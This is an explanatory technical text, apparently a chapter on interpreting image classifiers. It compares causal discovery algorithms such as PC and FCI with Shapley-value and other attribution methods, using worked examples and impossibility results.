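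**PC repeats the tests with other variables held fixed.** Among pictures with visible stripes, the classifier outputs "zebra" 90% of the time at either distance. Distance and prediction are therefore independent given stripes, so PC deletes the line between them. It deletes the line between fog and prediction for the same reason. The three remaining lines all meet at "stripes". PC then holds two variables fixed at a time but finds no more independences.

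PC orients some of the arrows by finding colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, such as stripes in distance → stripes ← fog. Two causes of a collider can be independent but become associated once we know its value. For example, if a picture taken from nearby shows no stripes, fog becomes a likelier explanation. To find colliders, PC looks for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour and checks whether it had to hold that neighbour fixed to make them independent. Distance and fog were independent without holding stripes fixed, so stripes must be a collider and both arrows point into it.

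The line between stripes and prediction does not have a direction yet. If the arrow pointed towards stripes, stripes would be a collider between distance and prediction, and holding stripes fixed would not have made distance and prediction independent. The arrow must therefore run from stripes to prediction.

In this example PC recovers the whole graph, and it would have found the last arrow even without the rule against arrows from Ŷ. The original algorithm could give a different graph if the columns of the table were reordered. A later version, PC-stable, corrects this by updating each variable's list of neighbours only after finishing all tests of a given size.

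### Arrows that observation cannot orient

Without the fog column, PC would know much less. Distance and prediction would still be independent given stripes, but three graphs imply exactly that:

- distance → stripes → prediction
- distance ← stripes → prediction
- distance ← stripes ← prediction

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, explain that such graphs have the same lines and the same colliders between unconnected variables, and that no set of independence tests can distinguish them. More images would not help, so PC leaves a line without an arrowhead wherever its direction differs between equivalent graphs.

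This is less of a problem for explaining a classifier than for most uses of causal discovery, because we already know that the prediction comes last. That excludes the third graph. The first two relate distance and stripes differently, but stripes affect the prediction in both.

The more serious problem is that PC assumes the recorded variables have no unrecorded common causes. Because arrows from the prediction Ŷ are also ruled out, every edge that remains attached to Ŷ must be an arrow from a concept to Ŷ. If an unrecorded feature explains the association between a concept and Ŷ, PC cannot represent it correctly.

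### FCI and hidden common causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for common causes that are missing from the table. Like PC, it begins by connecting every pair of variables and then deleting lines. It then runs further tests with larger sets of variables held fixed, because hidden causes can leave lines that PC's tests would not remove. Finally, it marks each end of each remaining line. An arrowhead at a variable means it does not cause the variable at the other end, a plain tail means it does, and a circle means either is possible given the data.

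In the earlier example, the classifier uses stripes, but here nobody has recorded them. Grass and the prediction are associated because both depend on the savannah setting. With only these two columns, FCI could not tell whether the classifier uses grass. Suppose we add a third column for the camera's angle, and that pointing the camera down brings more grass into the picture but doesn't affect the stripes.

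Camera angle and grass are then associated, and so are grass and prediction, but angle and prediction are independent. That makes grass a collider, so both lines have an arrowhead at grass. The prediction also has an arrowhead, because it cannot cause a concept. The result is grass ↔ Ŷ, which means a hidden common cause links the two and the classifier does not use the grass. This also makes sense without the algorithm, because if grass did affect the output, pointing the camera down would have changed the predictions.

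By the same rule, PC would orient the line as an arrow from the prediction to the grass, which is impossible.

FCI can sometimes also rule out a hidden common cause. In the fog example, suppose an unrecorded feature affected both the visible stripes and the prediction. Stripes would be a collider between distance and that feature, so holding stripes fixed would create an association between distance and prediction. The tests detected no such association, so FCI can draw stripes → Ŷ.

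| Edge | What it claims about the classifier | Expected result of changing Z in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction | Some predictions change |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z and the prediction have an unrecorded common cause, and Z is not a cause | No predictions change |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or there is an unrecorded common cause, or both | Unknown |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent once some set of recorded concepts is held fixed | Predictions change only if Z affects another concept that matters |

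*Z is any recorded concept. The circle is the letter o in the third edge.*

A feature with no edge to the prediction can still affect it indirectly. In the fog example, distance has no edge to the prediction, yet moving the camera back would change many predictions because it would hide the stripes. An arrow also does not show how large an effect is.

The circle in Z o→ Ŷ is common in practice because ruling out a hidden common cause requires a suitable third variable, which many data tables lack. Sani and colleagues argue that a graph with no definite causes is still a result, because it shows that the chosen concepts and background knowledge are not enough to identify them. When measuring how stable a cause was, they counted Z → Ŷ and Z o→ Ŷ together, so a concept's high count could come largely from edges that don't rule out confounding.

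### What the algorithms assume

Inferring arrows from independences requires two assumptions. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once we know its direct causes. This is why distance gave no further information about the prediction once we knew whether the stripes were visible. Conversely, the faithfulness assumption is that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and not a coincidence.

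Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose tall grass raises the zebra score because the network associates it with zebras, but also lowers the score by hiding the stripes. Using the kind of equations that Averin and colleagues give for such a case, we can write

stripes = −a × grass + e₁

score = b × stripes + ab × grass + e₂

where a and b are positive and e₁ and e₂ are random variation unrelated to the grass. Substituting the first line into the second makes the grass terms disappear, leaving score = b × e₁ + e₂. The score is then independent of the grass, so the algorithm deletes the line between them, even though the network uses grass. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but a near miss can have the same result because a small sample may not reveal the weak association that remains.

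Sani and colleagues also assume that no concept completely determines another. Chalupka and colleagues give the simplest example of a violation, x and 2x, which cannot be distinct causal variables. Suppose a table has one column for "striped coat" and another for "patterned coat", and every patterned coat in the dataset is striped. Holding either column fixed also fixes the other, which then has no remaining association with the prediction. An algorithm could therefore delete the lines connecting both columns to the prediction and report that a feature the classifier relies on has no effect. Annotated datasets contain many such near-duplicates, which is one reason to merge or remove concepts before running the algorithm.

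Finally, the tests need enough data to be reliable. Each additional variable held fixed divides the pictures into smaller groups. Sani and colleagues had 3,538 bird pictures, and some of their concepts had five possible values. Four such concepts define 625 combinations, with fewer than six pictures each on average, and the test still has to compare nine bird classes within them. They therefore never held more than four concepts fixed at once, so the algorithm will miss any independence that appears only when five or more are fixed.

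If a test wrongly finds an association, an extra line stays in the graph. If it wrongly finds independence, the algorithm deletes a real line and may then orient others incorrectly, since it uses the record of deletions to find colliders. Averin and colleagues regard correct test results as arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. Better tests can only partly solve this problem. Averin and colleagues also report a proof that no test can limit false alarms for every possible distribution and still detect real associations, so every useful test has to assume something about the data.

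Resampling the table shows how much the graph depends on which pictures the table includes. It does not protect against false assumptions, because two duplicate columns or two cancelling effects will appear in nearly every resample. Glymour and colleagues advise against trusting results that vary widely between resamples, but warn that stable results can also be wrong.

### GES and LiNGAM

GES (Greedy Equivalence Search), another well-known algorithm, starts with a graph that has no edges. It repeatedly adds the edge that most improves a score for how well the graph fits the data, usually with a penalty for complexity, until no addition helps. It then removes edges in the same way. With enough data, GES finds the same set of equivalent graphs as PC, though the two can differ on small samples.

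LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model) can distinguish graphs that PC and GES cannot. It assumes that each effect is a linear function of its causes plus non-Gaussian noise, as in Y = bX + ε. If X is the cause, the remainder Y − bX is independent of X. Fitting X as a linear function of Y instead leaves a remainder that depends on Y. This asymmetry gives the arrow's direction even with only two variables.

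| Algorithm | How it chooses edges | Allows hidden common causes? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Deletes lines after independence tests | No | A set of equivalent graphs |
| FCI | Deletes lines after independence tests | Yes | A graph with arrowheads, tails and circles |
| GES | Adds and removes edges to improve a score | No | A set of equivalent graphs |
| LiNGAM | Checks which direction leaves independent noise | No | A single graph |

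LiNGAM's main advantage is that it can find the direction of arrows, but this matters less for image classifiers because we already know which way any arrow between a concept and the prediction must point. Its assumptions also fit the data poorly, because concepts are often yes-or-no variables and the prediction is often just a class name. Glymour and colleagues note that direction is generally hard to recover from discrete data. Neither GES nor LiNGAM in its standard form can return Z ↔ Ŷ, the result that would show that a concept such as grass does not cause the prediction. GFCI uses GES to propose lines and FCI to remove some and orient the rest, and it has been more accurate than the original FCI in many simulations.

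## One artificial classifier explained both ways

An explanation is much easier to check when we already know what the classifier uses. Sani and colleagues built such a case for an earlier version of their paper by adapting the bar pictures of Chalupka and colleagues. They used it to test causal discovery, but the classifier is simple enough that we can also work out its Shapley values by hand.

### The pictures and the network

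Each black-and-white picture contains some combination of a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), along with random pixel noise. Two hidden numbers, U₁ and U₂, are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The shapes and the label Y then follow these equations:

- H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)
- V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)
- C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)
- R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))
- Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))

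A Bernoulli(p) variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The function expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A high U₁ makes a horizontal bar likely and a vertical bar unlikely, so the correlation between the two bars is −1/3. Rectangles are more common in pictures with a horizontal bar or a circle. Only the vertical bar and the circle affect the label.

Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the label from the pixels. Its accuracy was 81%. That may sound mediocre, but the label is partly random, and the equations imply that no classifier could do much better:

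| Shapes that matter | Chance that the label is 1 | Best guess | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 0 | 62% |
| Circle only | 78% | 1 | 78% |
| Vertical bar only | 88% | 1 | 88% |
| Both | 98% | 1 | 98% |

*Calculated from the equations. Each row covers a quarter of the pictures.*

The average of the last column is 81.4%. To reach that accuracy, a classifier has to output 1 whenever the picture contains a vertical bar or a circle. A classifier that always output 1 would be right 75% of the time, and one that used only the vertical bar, 68%. Sampling error aside, a network whose accuracy rounds to 81% can depart from the rule "V or C" on at most about 4% of pictures. The calculations below therefore treat the prediction Ŷ as exactly "V or C".

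### The causal graph without the circle

Sani and colleagues deliberately left the circle out of the list of concepts to imitate an annotator who overlooks something the classifier uses. The input to FCI therefore has four columns: H, V, R and Ŷ.

All six pairs are associated, so FCI deletes no edges at first. It then repeats the tests with one variable held fixed and finds two independences.

1. H and Ŷ are independent given V. If there is a vertical bar, the prediction is always 1. If there isn't, the prediction is 1 for the half of the pictures that contain a circle, whether or not they also contain a horizontal bar.
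2. R and V are independent given H. The vertical bar is related to the rectangle only through the horizontal bar.

FCI deletes those two lines, and the other four form the ring H–V–Ŷ–R–H. It separated H from Ŷ without holding R fixed, so R is a collider and both of its lines get an arrowhead at R. It also separated V from R without holding Ŷ fixed, so Ŷ is a collider between them. The line between R and Ŷ therefore has an arrowhead at each end (R ↔ Ŷ), and the line between V and Ŷ has one only at Ŷ (V o→ Ŷ).

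The first edge correctly indicates that the rectangle does not affect the prediction. Horizontal bars make rectangles more common, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would still be associated with it after FCI held V fixed. The edge also shows that the rectangle and the prediction have a common cause missing from the table. This gives the analyst a reason to go back to the pictures, although the edge does not identify the cause as a circle, since an unrecorded difference in brightness could have produced the same edge. If the analyst then records the circles and runs FCI again with enough data, FCI returns C o→ Ŷ and no edge between R and Ŷ.

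The vertical bar does affect the prediction, but the circle at V in the second edge leaves this open. FCI keeps the circle because the same independences would appear if vertical bars caused horizontal bars and a hidden factor linked vertical bars to the prediction. An analyst who knew that vertical bars do not cause horizontal ones could rule out that structure and would get V → Ŷ.

Sani and colleagues describe H as marginally independent of Y (independent with nothing held fixed), but their equations imply that the two are dependent. The label is 1 for 69% of pictures with a horizontal bar and 81% of those without one, and the prediction is 1 for 67% and 83%, respectively. If H and Ŷ had been independent with nothing held fixed, FCI would have marked V as a collider between them, and its graph would have wrongly shown that the vertical bar does not cause the prediction.

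### Shapley values for one picture

The classifier predicts 1 for a picture that contains all four shapes. We treat each shape as one region and assume that a hidden shape is present half the time, independently of the others. With everything hidden, the average prediction is 0.75. Revealing the vertical bar or the circle raises it to 1, so whichever of the two is revealed first adds 0.25 and the other adds 0. Each comes before the other in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125. Revealing the horizontal bar or the rectangle never changes the average, so their Shapley values are 0.

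| Shape | Does the classifier use it? | FCI without the circle column | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | Yes | V o→ Ŷ (a possible cause) | 0.125 |
| Circle | Yes | Not in the graph | 0.125 |
| Horizontal bar | No | No edge to Ŷ | 0 |
| Rectangle | No | R ↔ Ŷ (not a cause) | 0 |

The heatmap has a clear advantage here. It attributes the prediction to pixels and needs no list of concepts, so it would mark the circle that the annotator forgot. Shapley values for annotated concepts would not have this advantage. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Sani and colleagues give an example in which a concept affects the prediction but gets a Shapley value of zero because a related concept is missing from the list, even though the method is meant to adjust for confounding.

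The zeros for the horizontal bar and the rectangle depend on how the method fills in hidden shapes. Suppose it fills them in based on how they correlate with the visible shapes in the dataset. A visible horizontal bar then makes a vertical bar less likely, which lowers the average prediction from 0.75 to 0.67. The vertical bar and the circle score about 0.136 each, the rectangle scores 0.004 and the horizontal bar scores −0.027. The heatmap would show the horizontal bar as weak evidence against a prediction of 1, although the classifier ignores it.

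A shape's score is not the effect of erasing it, as with the grass in the zebra photograph. Erasing only the vertical bar from this picture leaves the prediction at 1 because the circle is still there, and erasing only the circle also leaves it at 1.

Pictures with neither shape are harder to explain with a heatmap. The classifier outputs 0 for them because the vertical bar and the circle are missing, and a missing shape has no pixels to mark. The graph does not have this problem, since its variables record absence as well as presence.

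### How easily FCI could lose the warning

The edge R ↔ Ŷ is the only sign in the graph that a cause is missing, and it depends on a weak association. The equations imply that the prediction is 1 for 76.0% of pictures with a rectangle and 73.2% of those without one.

The difference is small because two relationships between rectangles and predictions partly cancel. Circles make both a rectangle and a prediction of 1 more likely, which alone would produce a gap of about 6 percentage points. Horizontal bars also make rectangles more likely, but they tend to appear without vertical bars, so predictions of 1 are less common when they are present. This alone would produce a gap of about 3 points in the other direction.

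A chi-square test, which Averin and colleagues describe as one of the standard choices for categorical data, can show whether FCI would detect the remaining dependence. The test takes the difference between the number of pictures in each cell of a table and the number expected under independence, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. With 5,000 pictures, about 2,449 should have both a rectangle and a prediction of 1, compared with 2,418 under independence. Before rounding, the difference is 32 pictures in each of the four cells.

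| Pictures given to FCI | Chi-square if the data match the equations exactly | Cut-off at the 5% level | Chance of detecting the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 3.84 | 28% |
| 5,000 | 4.65 | 3.84 | 58% |
| 8,400 | 7.8 | 3.84 | 80% |

*Calculated from the equations and the rule "V or C".*

Even with all 5,000 pictures, the test would detect the association only about 60% of the time. At the stricter 0.5% level, which Sani and colleagues used in the 2025 version, the cut-off is 7.88 and the chance of detection falls to about 26%.

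In the same table, the association between rectangles and predictions is much clearer when V is held fixed, with a chi-square of about 32 for 5,000 pictures. But FCI first runs the test with nothing held fixed, and if it deletes the line between them at that stage, the later test cannot restore it.

Losing the edge between R and Ŷ would also turn the ring into a chain, R–H–V–Ŷ, with no colliders. The only arrowhead left would be the one at Ŷ, which comes from the rule that a prediction cannot cause a picture's content. The graph would still not attribute the prediction to the rectangle, but V o→ Ŷ would be the only edge attached to the prediction, so the vertical bar would look like the whole explanation. Resampling would probably reveal the problem in this case, because the edge between R and Ŷ would appear in only some of the resampled tables.

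Near-cancellations like this one may be common. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) studied linear models with normally distributed noise and effects of random strength. They found that a surprisingly large share of these models can have at least one real association within 0.01 of zero, even with only ten variables and about two neighbours for each. One reason is that each pair of variables gives another chance for a near-cancellation with every set of variables the algorithm might hold fixed. The bars and circles have the same problem with only four columns, although they are not a linear model. The correlation between the rectangle and the prediction is 0.030, and with 5,000 pictures the test detects only correlations of at least 0.028.

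### Either shape or both

For the 2025 version, Sani and colleagues used a new simulation in which the label comes first and makes some shapes more or less likely, and a triangle (T) replaces the rectangle. They trained a network on 2,500 images to recognise the four shapes, then trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images to predict the label from the network's outputs. This let them control which shapes the classifier used. The coefficients were 1.56 for the horizontal bar and 1.28 for the vertical bar, but below 0.1 for the circle and triangle.

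The intercept was −1.83, and the classifier outputs 1 when the total is above zero. Two bars bring the total above zero, but one bar does not, even with a circle and a triangle in the picture. The classifier therefore follows the rule "H and V", as long as the network recognises the shapes correctly. The equations imply that this rule is right 78.1% of the time and that no other rule does better. The reported accuracy was 77.9%.

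This time the researchers left the horizontal bar out of the concept list. FCI again identified the vertical bar as a possible cause and ruled out the triangle, the distractor, with T ↔ Ŷ. It could rule out the triangle because the circle is associated with the triangle but not with the prediction. The result is also much less fragile than the earlier one. Triangles appear in 62% of the pictures that the classifier puts in class 1 and 21% of the rest, which gives a chi-square above 800 for 5,000 pictures.

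The first simulated classifier needs either of two shapes and the second needs both, but neither kind of explanation captures this difference. FCI connects the vertical bar to the prediction with the same kind of edge in each case. Shapley values can also be identical. If the method replaces hidden shapes with blank background, the two relevant shapes score 0.5 each for both classifiers. A shape gets all the credit in the first classifier when it is added before the other, and in the second when it is added after. Erasing one of the two shapes from a picture that contains both would distinguish the classifiers, because the first would still output 1 and the second would switch to 0.

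## What theory says each kind of explanation can establish

The classifier in the bars-and-circles example does not use the horizontal bar. The bar's Shapley value was 0 with one way of filling in hidden shapes and −0.027 with another. The values differ because SHAP can average over hidden features in different ways, and the right choice depends on the question being asked.

### Two ways to average over hidden features

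When a set S of features is visible, the conditional average, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], fills in the hidden features with values that typically accompany the visible ones. The marginal average draws the hidden features from the whole dataset, regardless of the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average, which is easier to compute.

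Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was the right definition all along. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, which is 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both features are 1, the averages are:

| Visible features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
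|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averages, revealing the second feature first adds 0.5 and revealing it last adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. With marginal averages, its Shapley value is 0. The conditional version assigns a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses because that feature's value determines the other's.

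The argument for marginal averages rests on a distinction between a feature of an object in the world and the number fed into the model. The two normally match, but we can change the number without changing the object, and the other inputs then stay the same. So if do() refers to the inputs, the average output under do(X_S = x_S) is exactly the marginal average, and we can calculate it without knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

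*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) calculates the size of the error for a linear model, f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal Shapley value of the first feature is β₁x₁. The conditional value adds (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂), so the first feature gets a value of ρβ₂x₁/2 even when β₁ = 0. The paper also shows that the conditional values average the results of two causal assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first, both of which can be false.

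Marginal averaging makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse. It can produce a zebra's head surrounded by patches of unrelated photographs or, in Rozenfeld's example, a person under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem rather than a flaw in the definition.

### Effects that pass through other features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues objected in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) that marginal values leave out part of what people mean by a cause. For example, a gene that affects a prediction only through a symptom gets no credit. Their causal Shapley values also use do(), but apply it to features in the world, so hidden features respond to the visible ones that cause them.

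One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose it predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree, and the temperature averages 10 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 14 in autumn. On a 13-degree day in either season, it predicts 30 more rentals than its average for the year.

| Day at 13 degrees | Marginal: season | Marginal: temperature | Causal: season | Causal: temperature |
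|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | +30 | −30 | +60 |
| Autumn | 0 | +30 | +20 | +10 |

*Calculated from the formulas of Heskes and colleagues with invented temperatures.*

Setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature by 6 degrees, which reduces rentals by 60. The season therefore contributes −60 if we reveal it before the temperature and 0 if we reveal it afterwards, so its average contribution is −30. An asymmetric variant always reveals causes before their effects, so it gives the season −60.

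The marginal values correctly describe the effect of editing the "season" entry in the spreadsheet. The causal values describe what a change of season would do, and they show that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. But the causal values depend on the causal graph. If temperature and season only shared a common cause, the season's causal value would be 0, while the conditional values would not change.

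Someone editing a finished photograph should ask the marginal question, because repainting the grass does not alter the zebra. A photographer deciding where to stand should ask the causal question. In the fog example, distance affected the prediction only by hiding the stripes, so its marginal value would be 0 but its causal value would not. Causal discovery could supply a graph with the arrow from distance to stripes, so the two kinds of explanation can be combined here.

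### When an effect on the model marks a cause of the label

Marginal averages support causal claims about the prediction. People often infer that a feature that changes the prediction also causes the label. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, looked for conditions under which this inference is valid. They warn that a model can predict more drownings when someone enters higher ice-cream sales, even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning.

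Their measure is the average model intervention effect, or AMIE. For a yes-or-no feature Xᵢ,

AMIE(Xᵢ) = E[ P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′) ],

where the model supplies the probabilities, x′ stands for the other features of a case and the average runs over the dataset. It resembles the causal concept effect defined earlier, except that every other feature keeps its recorded value.

The main theorem says that a feature's AMIE is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the label. It has four conditions:

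- The faithfulness assumption holds.
- The model reproduces the true probabilities P(Y | X) exactly.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the label, even indirectly.

Under the Markov condition, if a feature adds no information once the direct causes are known, a model with the exact probabilities does not respond to it, so the feature's AMIE is 0.

A feature can be a direct cause of the label and still have an AMIE of 0, because its effects can cancel in the average. For example, it might raise the probability of the label by 0.2 in half the pictures and lower it by 0.2 in the other half. Faithfulness does not exclude this, since the feature can still be associated with the label if it correlates with whatever decides the sign of its effect. An AMIE of 0 is safe evidence that a feature is not a direct cause only if the individual effects are also zero.

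The fourth condition rules out many image problems. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so the theorem does not apply to a label that records the disease. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating image classification as a labelling process in which the features determine the label. That fits labels that people assign by looking at the image, but the theorem's conclusions are then about the annotators.

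High accuracy does not show that a model meets the second condition. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance data with known causes, and both reached 98.6% accuracy. The logistic regression's six largest AMIEs all belonged to direct causes of the cost for the insured car. The random forest's fourth-largest AMIE belonged to a severe accident, which is not a direct cause, so the two models cannot both have had the exact probabilities.

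Unobserved variables weaken the theorem by different amounts. If a direct cause of the label is missing from the data, a recorded cause of it (an "activator") or a recorded effect of it (a "proxy") will have a non-zero AMIE. Cheng and colleagues accept both as stand-ins. But they list three kinds of feature that can have a non-zero AMIE without being a cause or a stand-in:

| False positive | Does an independence test against the label expose it? |
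|---|---|
| A cause of a proxy | Yes, it is independent of the label |
| A feature that shares an unobserved cause with a proxy | Yes, it is independent of the label |
| A feature joined to the label by an "inducing path", a chain through unobserved variables that no choice of recorded features can block | No |

Cheng and colleagues say that AMIE has no causal interpretation if the missing cause has neither an activator nor a proxy. This applies to the grass in the earlier savannah example when nobody records the stripes or the habitat. Annotators respond only to stripes, but a model trained on their labels would learn to use the grass.

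In simulations, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement between true causes and non-zero AMIEs was at least 93% with no unobserved variables, 84% to 99% when the unobserved causes had stand-ins, and 69% to 86% when they did not. The printed formula for agreement divides the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, which can never give less than 100%, so they presumably meant the intersection. That measure falls only when AMIE misses a true cause, so the figures are little guide to false positives.

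### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the label but can improve predictions because it affects a proxy. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in pictures.

Suppose a classifier has to tell light-coated animals (z = 1) from dark-coated ones (z = −1), which are equally common. It receives the brightness of the coat, x₁, and of the grass, x₂. The grass shows only how bright the day was. In the notation of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, x = (1,0)z + noise. Let both noise terms have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so that

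x₁ = z + 0.8x₂ + 0.6e,

where e is independent noise with variance 1. The least-squares weights for predicting z follow from the variances of x₁ and x₂ (2 and 1) and their covariance (0.8):

w₁ = 1 / (2 × 1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.735 and w₂ = −0.8 / (2 × 1 − 0.8²) ≈ −0.588.

Substituting x₁ into the model's output gives

0.735x₁ − 0.588x₂ = 0.735z + 0.441e.

The lighting has vanished. The model reads the grass in order to subtract the lighting from the coat, and several questions about the grass now have different answers:

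| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the brightness of the grass associated with the label? | No |
| Is it associated with the prediction? | No |
| Does changing the grass alone change the output? | Yes, by −0.588 per unit |
| Does a brighter day change the output? | No, because the coat brightens too |
| Does the model need the grass? | Yes, accuracy is 95% with it and 84% without it |

Most attribution methods flag the grass. For a picture with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1, its score depends on the method:

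| Method | Score of the grass |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.588 |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | −0.588 |
| Marginal Shapley value | −0.588 |
| Causal Shapley value | −0.294 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.154 |
| Asymmetric causal Shapley value | 0 |
| Pattern | 0 |

*Calculated from the equations above.*

Pattern, an older method for linear models, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. Later work has extended it to non-linear models.

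Causal discovery makes the opposite mistake about the model, implying that it uses neither feature when it uses both. Suppose the table contains x₁, x₂ and the prediction. The grass and the prediction are independent, so PC and FCI delete the line between them at the first step. That deletion leads to a second error. The coat is associated with both the grass and the prediction, the same pattern as with the camera angle, the grass and the prediction earlier. FCI therefore draws a two-headed arrow between the coat and the prediction, which means that the coat is not a cause of the prediction either.

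Training causes the faithfulness assumption to fail here, because a well-trained model cancels suppressors exactly and does so systematically, not by coincidence. A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, so an input that is uncorrelated with the label must also be uncorrelated with the prediction. Similarly, if a classifier outputs the true probability of the class, its average score cannot vary with a feature that is independent of the label.

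When the table contains the label instead of the prediction, the independence test gives the right answer, because the brightness of the grass is independent of which animal is in the picture.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Without this property, they say, the scores cannot serve their intended purposes. A scientist may take a suppressor for a newly discovered sign of disease. An auditor who finds a non-zero score on a protected attribute, such as sex, cannot tell whether a hiring model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from another feature. Tests that delete features do not expose the problem, because deleting a suppressor also reduces accuracy.

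One reply is that the model does use the grass, since darkening the grass in an image editor raises the score. A reader could not predict this from a heatmap that left the grass blank. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "using a feature" means. They give an even simpler case in which the suppressor cancels completely and, they say, intervening on it would not affect the output. That is true of a change to the lighting itself, which also alters the coat, but not of a change to the grass pixels alone. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between the world and the input resolves most of this dispute.

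The reply successfully defends attribution as a description of the model, but it does not help a user who sees a red patch of grass and concludes that light-coated animals live in darker places. If the two features were independent, the weight of −0.588 would mean exactly that, but the user cannot tell from the heatmap whether they are independent.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Attribution scores have limits even as descriptions of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete methods have the adding-up property described earlier. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, linear methods give each feature the score it would get on its own.

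Take a model with a single input, the brightness of one pixel. The baseline is black (0), the pixel's actual brightness is 0.5, and two models behave as follows:

| Brightness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.8 |

By completeness, the pixel's score must be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both models. Brightening the pixel raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but we can't tell from the score which model we have. The score depends on what happens at the baseline, which may be far from the image we care about.

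The general theorem covers any number of features. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model with any given combination of behaviour near the picture and score for the feature. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. When a user relies only on the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", the chances of deciding correctly under each behaviour add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which is what a coin flip achieves. A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not guarantee that the output is insensitive to the feature.

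Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case need not be typical. For the simple family of models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, any complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at x = 1 wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, as were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. This experiment is weaker evidence about heatmaps as people use them, because readers look at regions and a small change to one pixel hardly affects a classifier.

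Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in a pixel can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such a pixel 92% of the time. For ten pixels together, a 90% detection rate takes about 20,000 queries. Direct testing works, but the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary separately.

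*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) traces the limits of attribution methods to the requirements placed on them. It shows that completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused features together force a method to behave like the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. The paper keeps only linearity and builds up scores from very simple models. In its two-feature example, the first feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the second. This avoids the need for a baseline, but the average output at one brightness does not show whether the output is rising or falling there.

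*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is the complexity of the model. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both are informative when the possible models are simple enough. For example, if a function can bend arbitrarily, a gradient of 2 doesn't determine how the output changes when the input increases by 0.1. If the function's second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, the output must rise by between 0.195 and 0.205. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work, though they note that networks trained to resist small disturbances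 tend to have more readable gradients.

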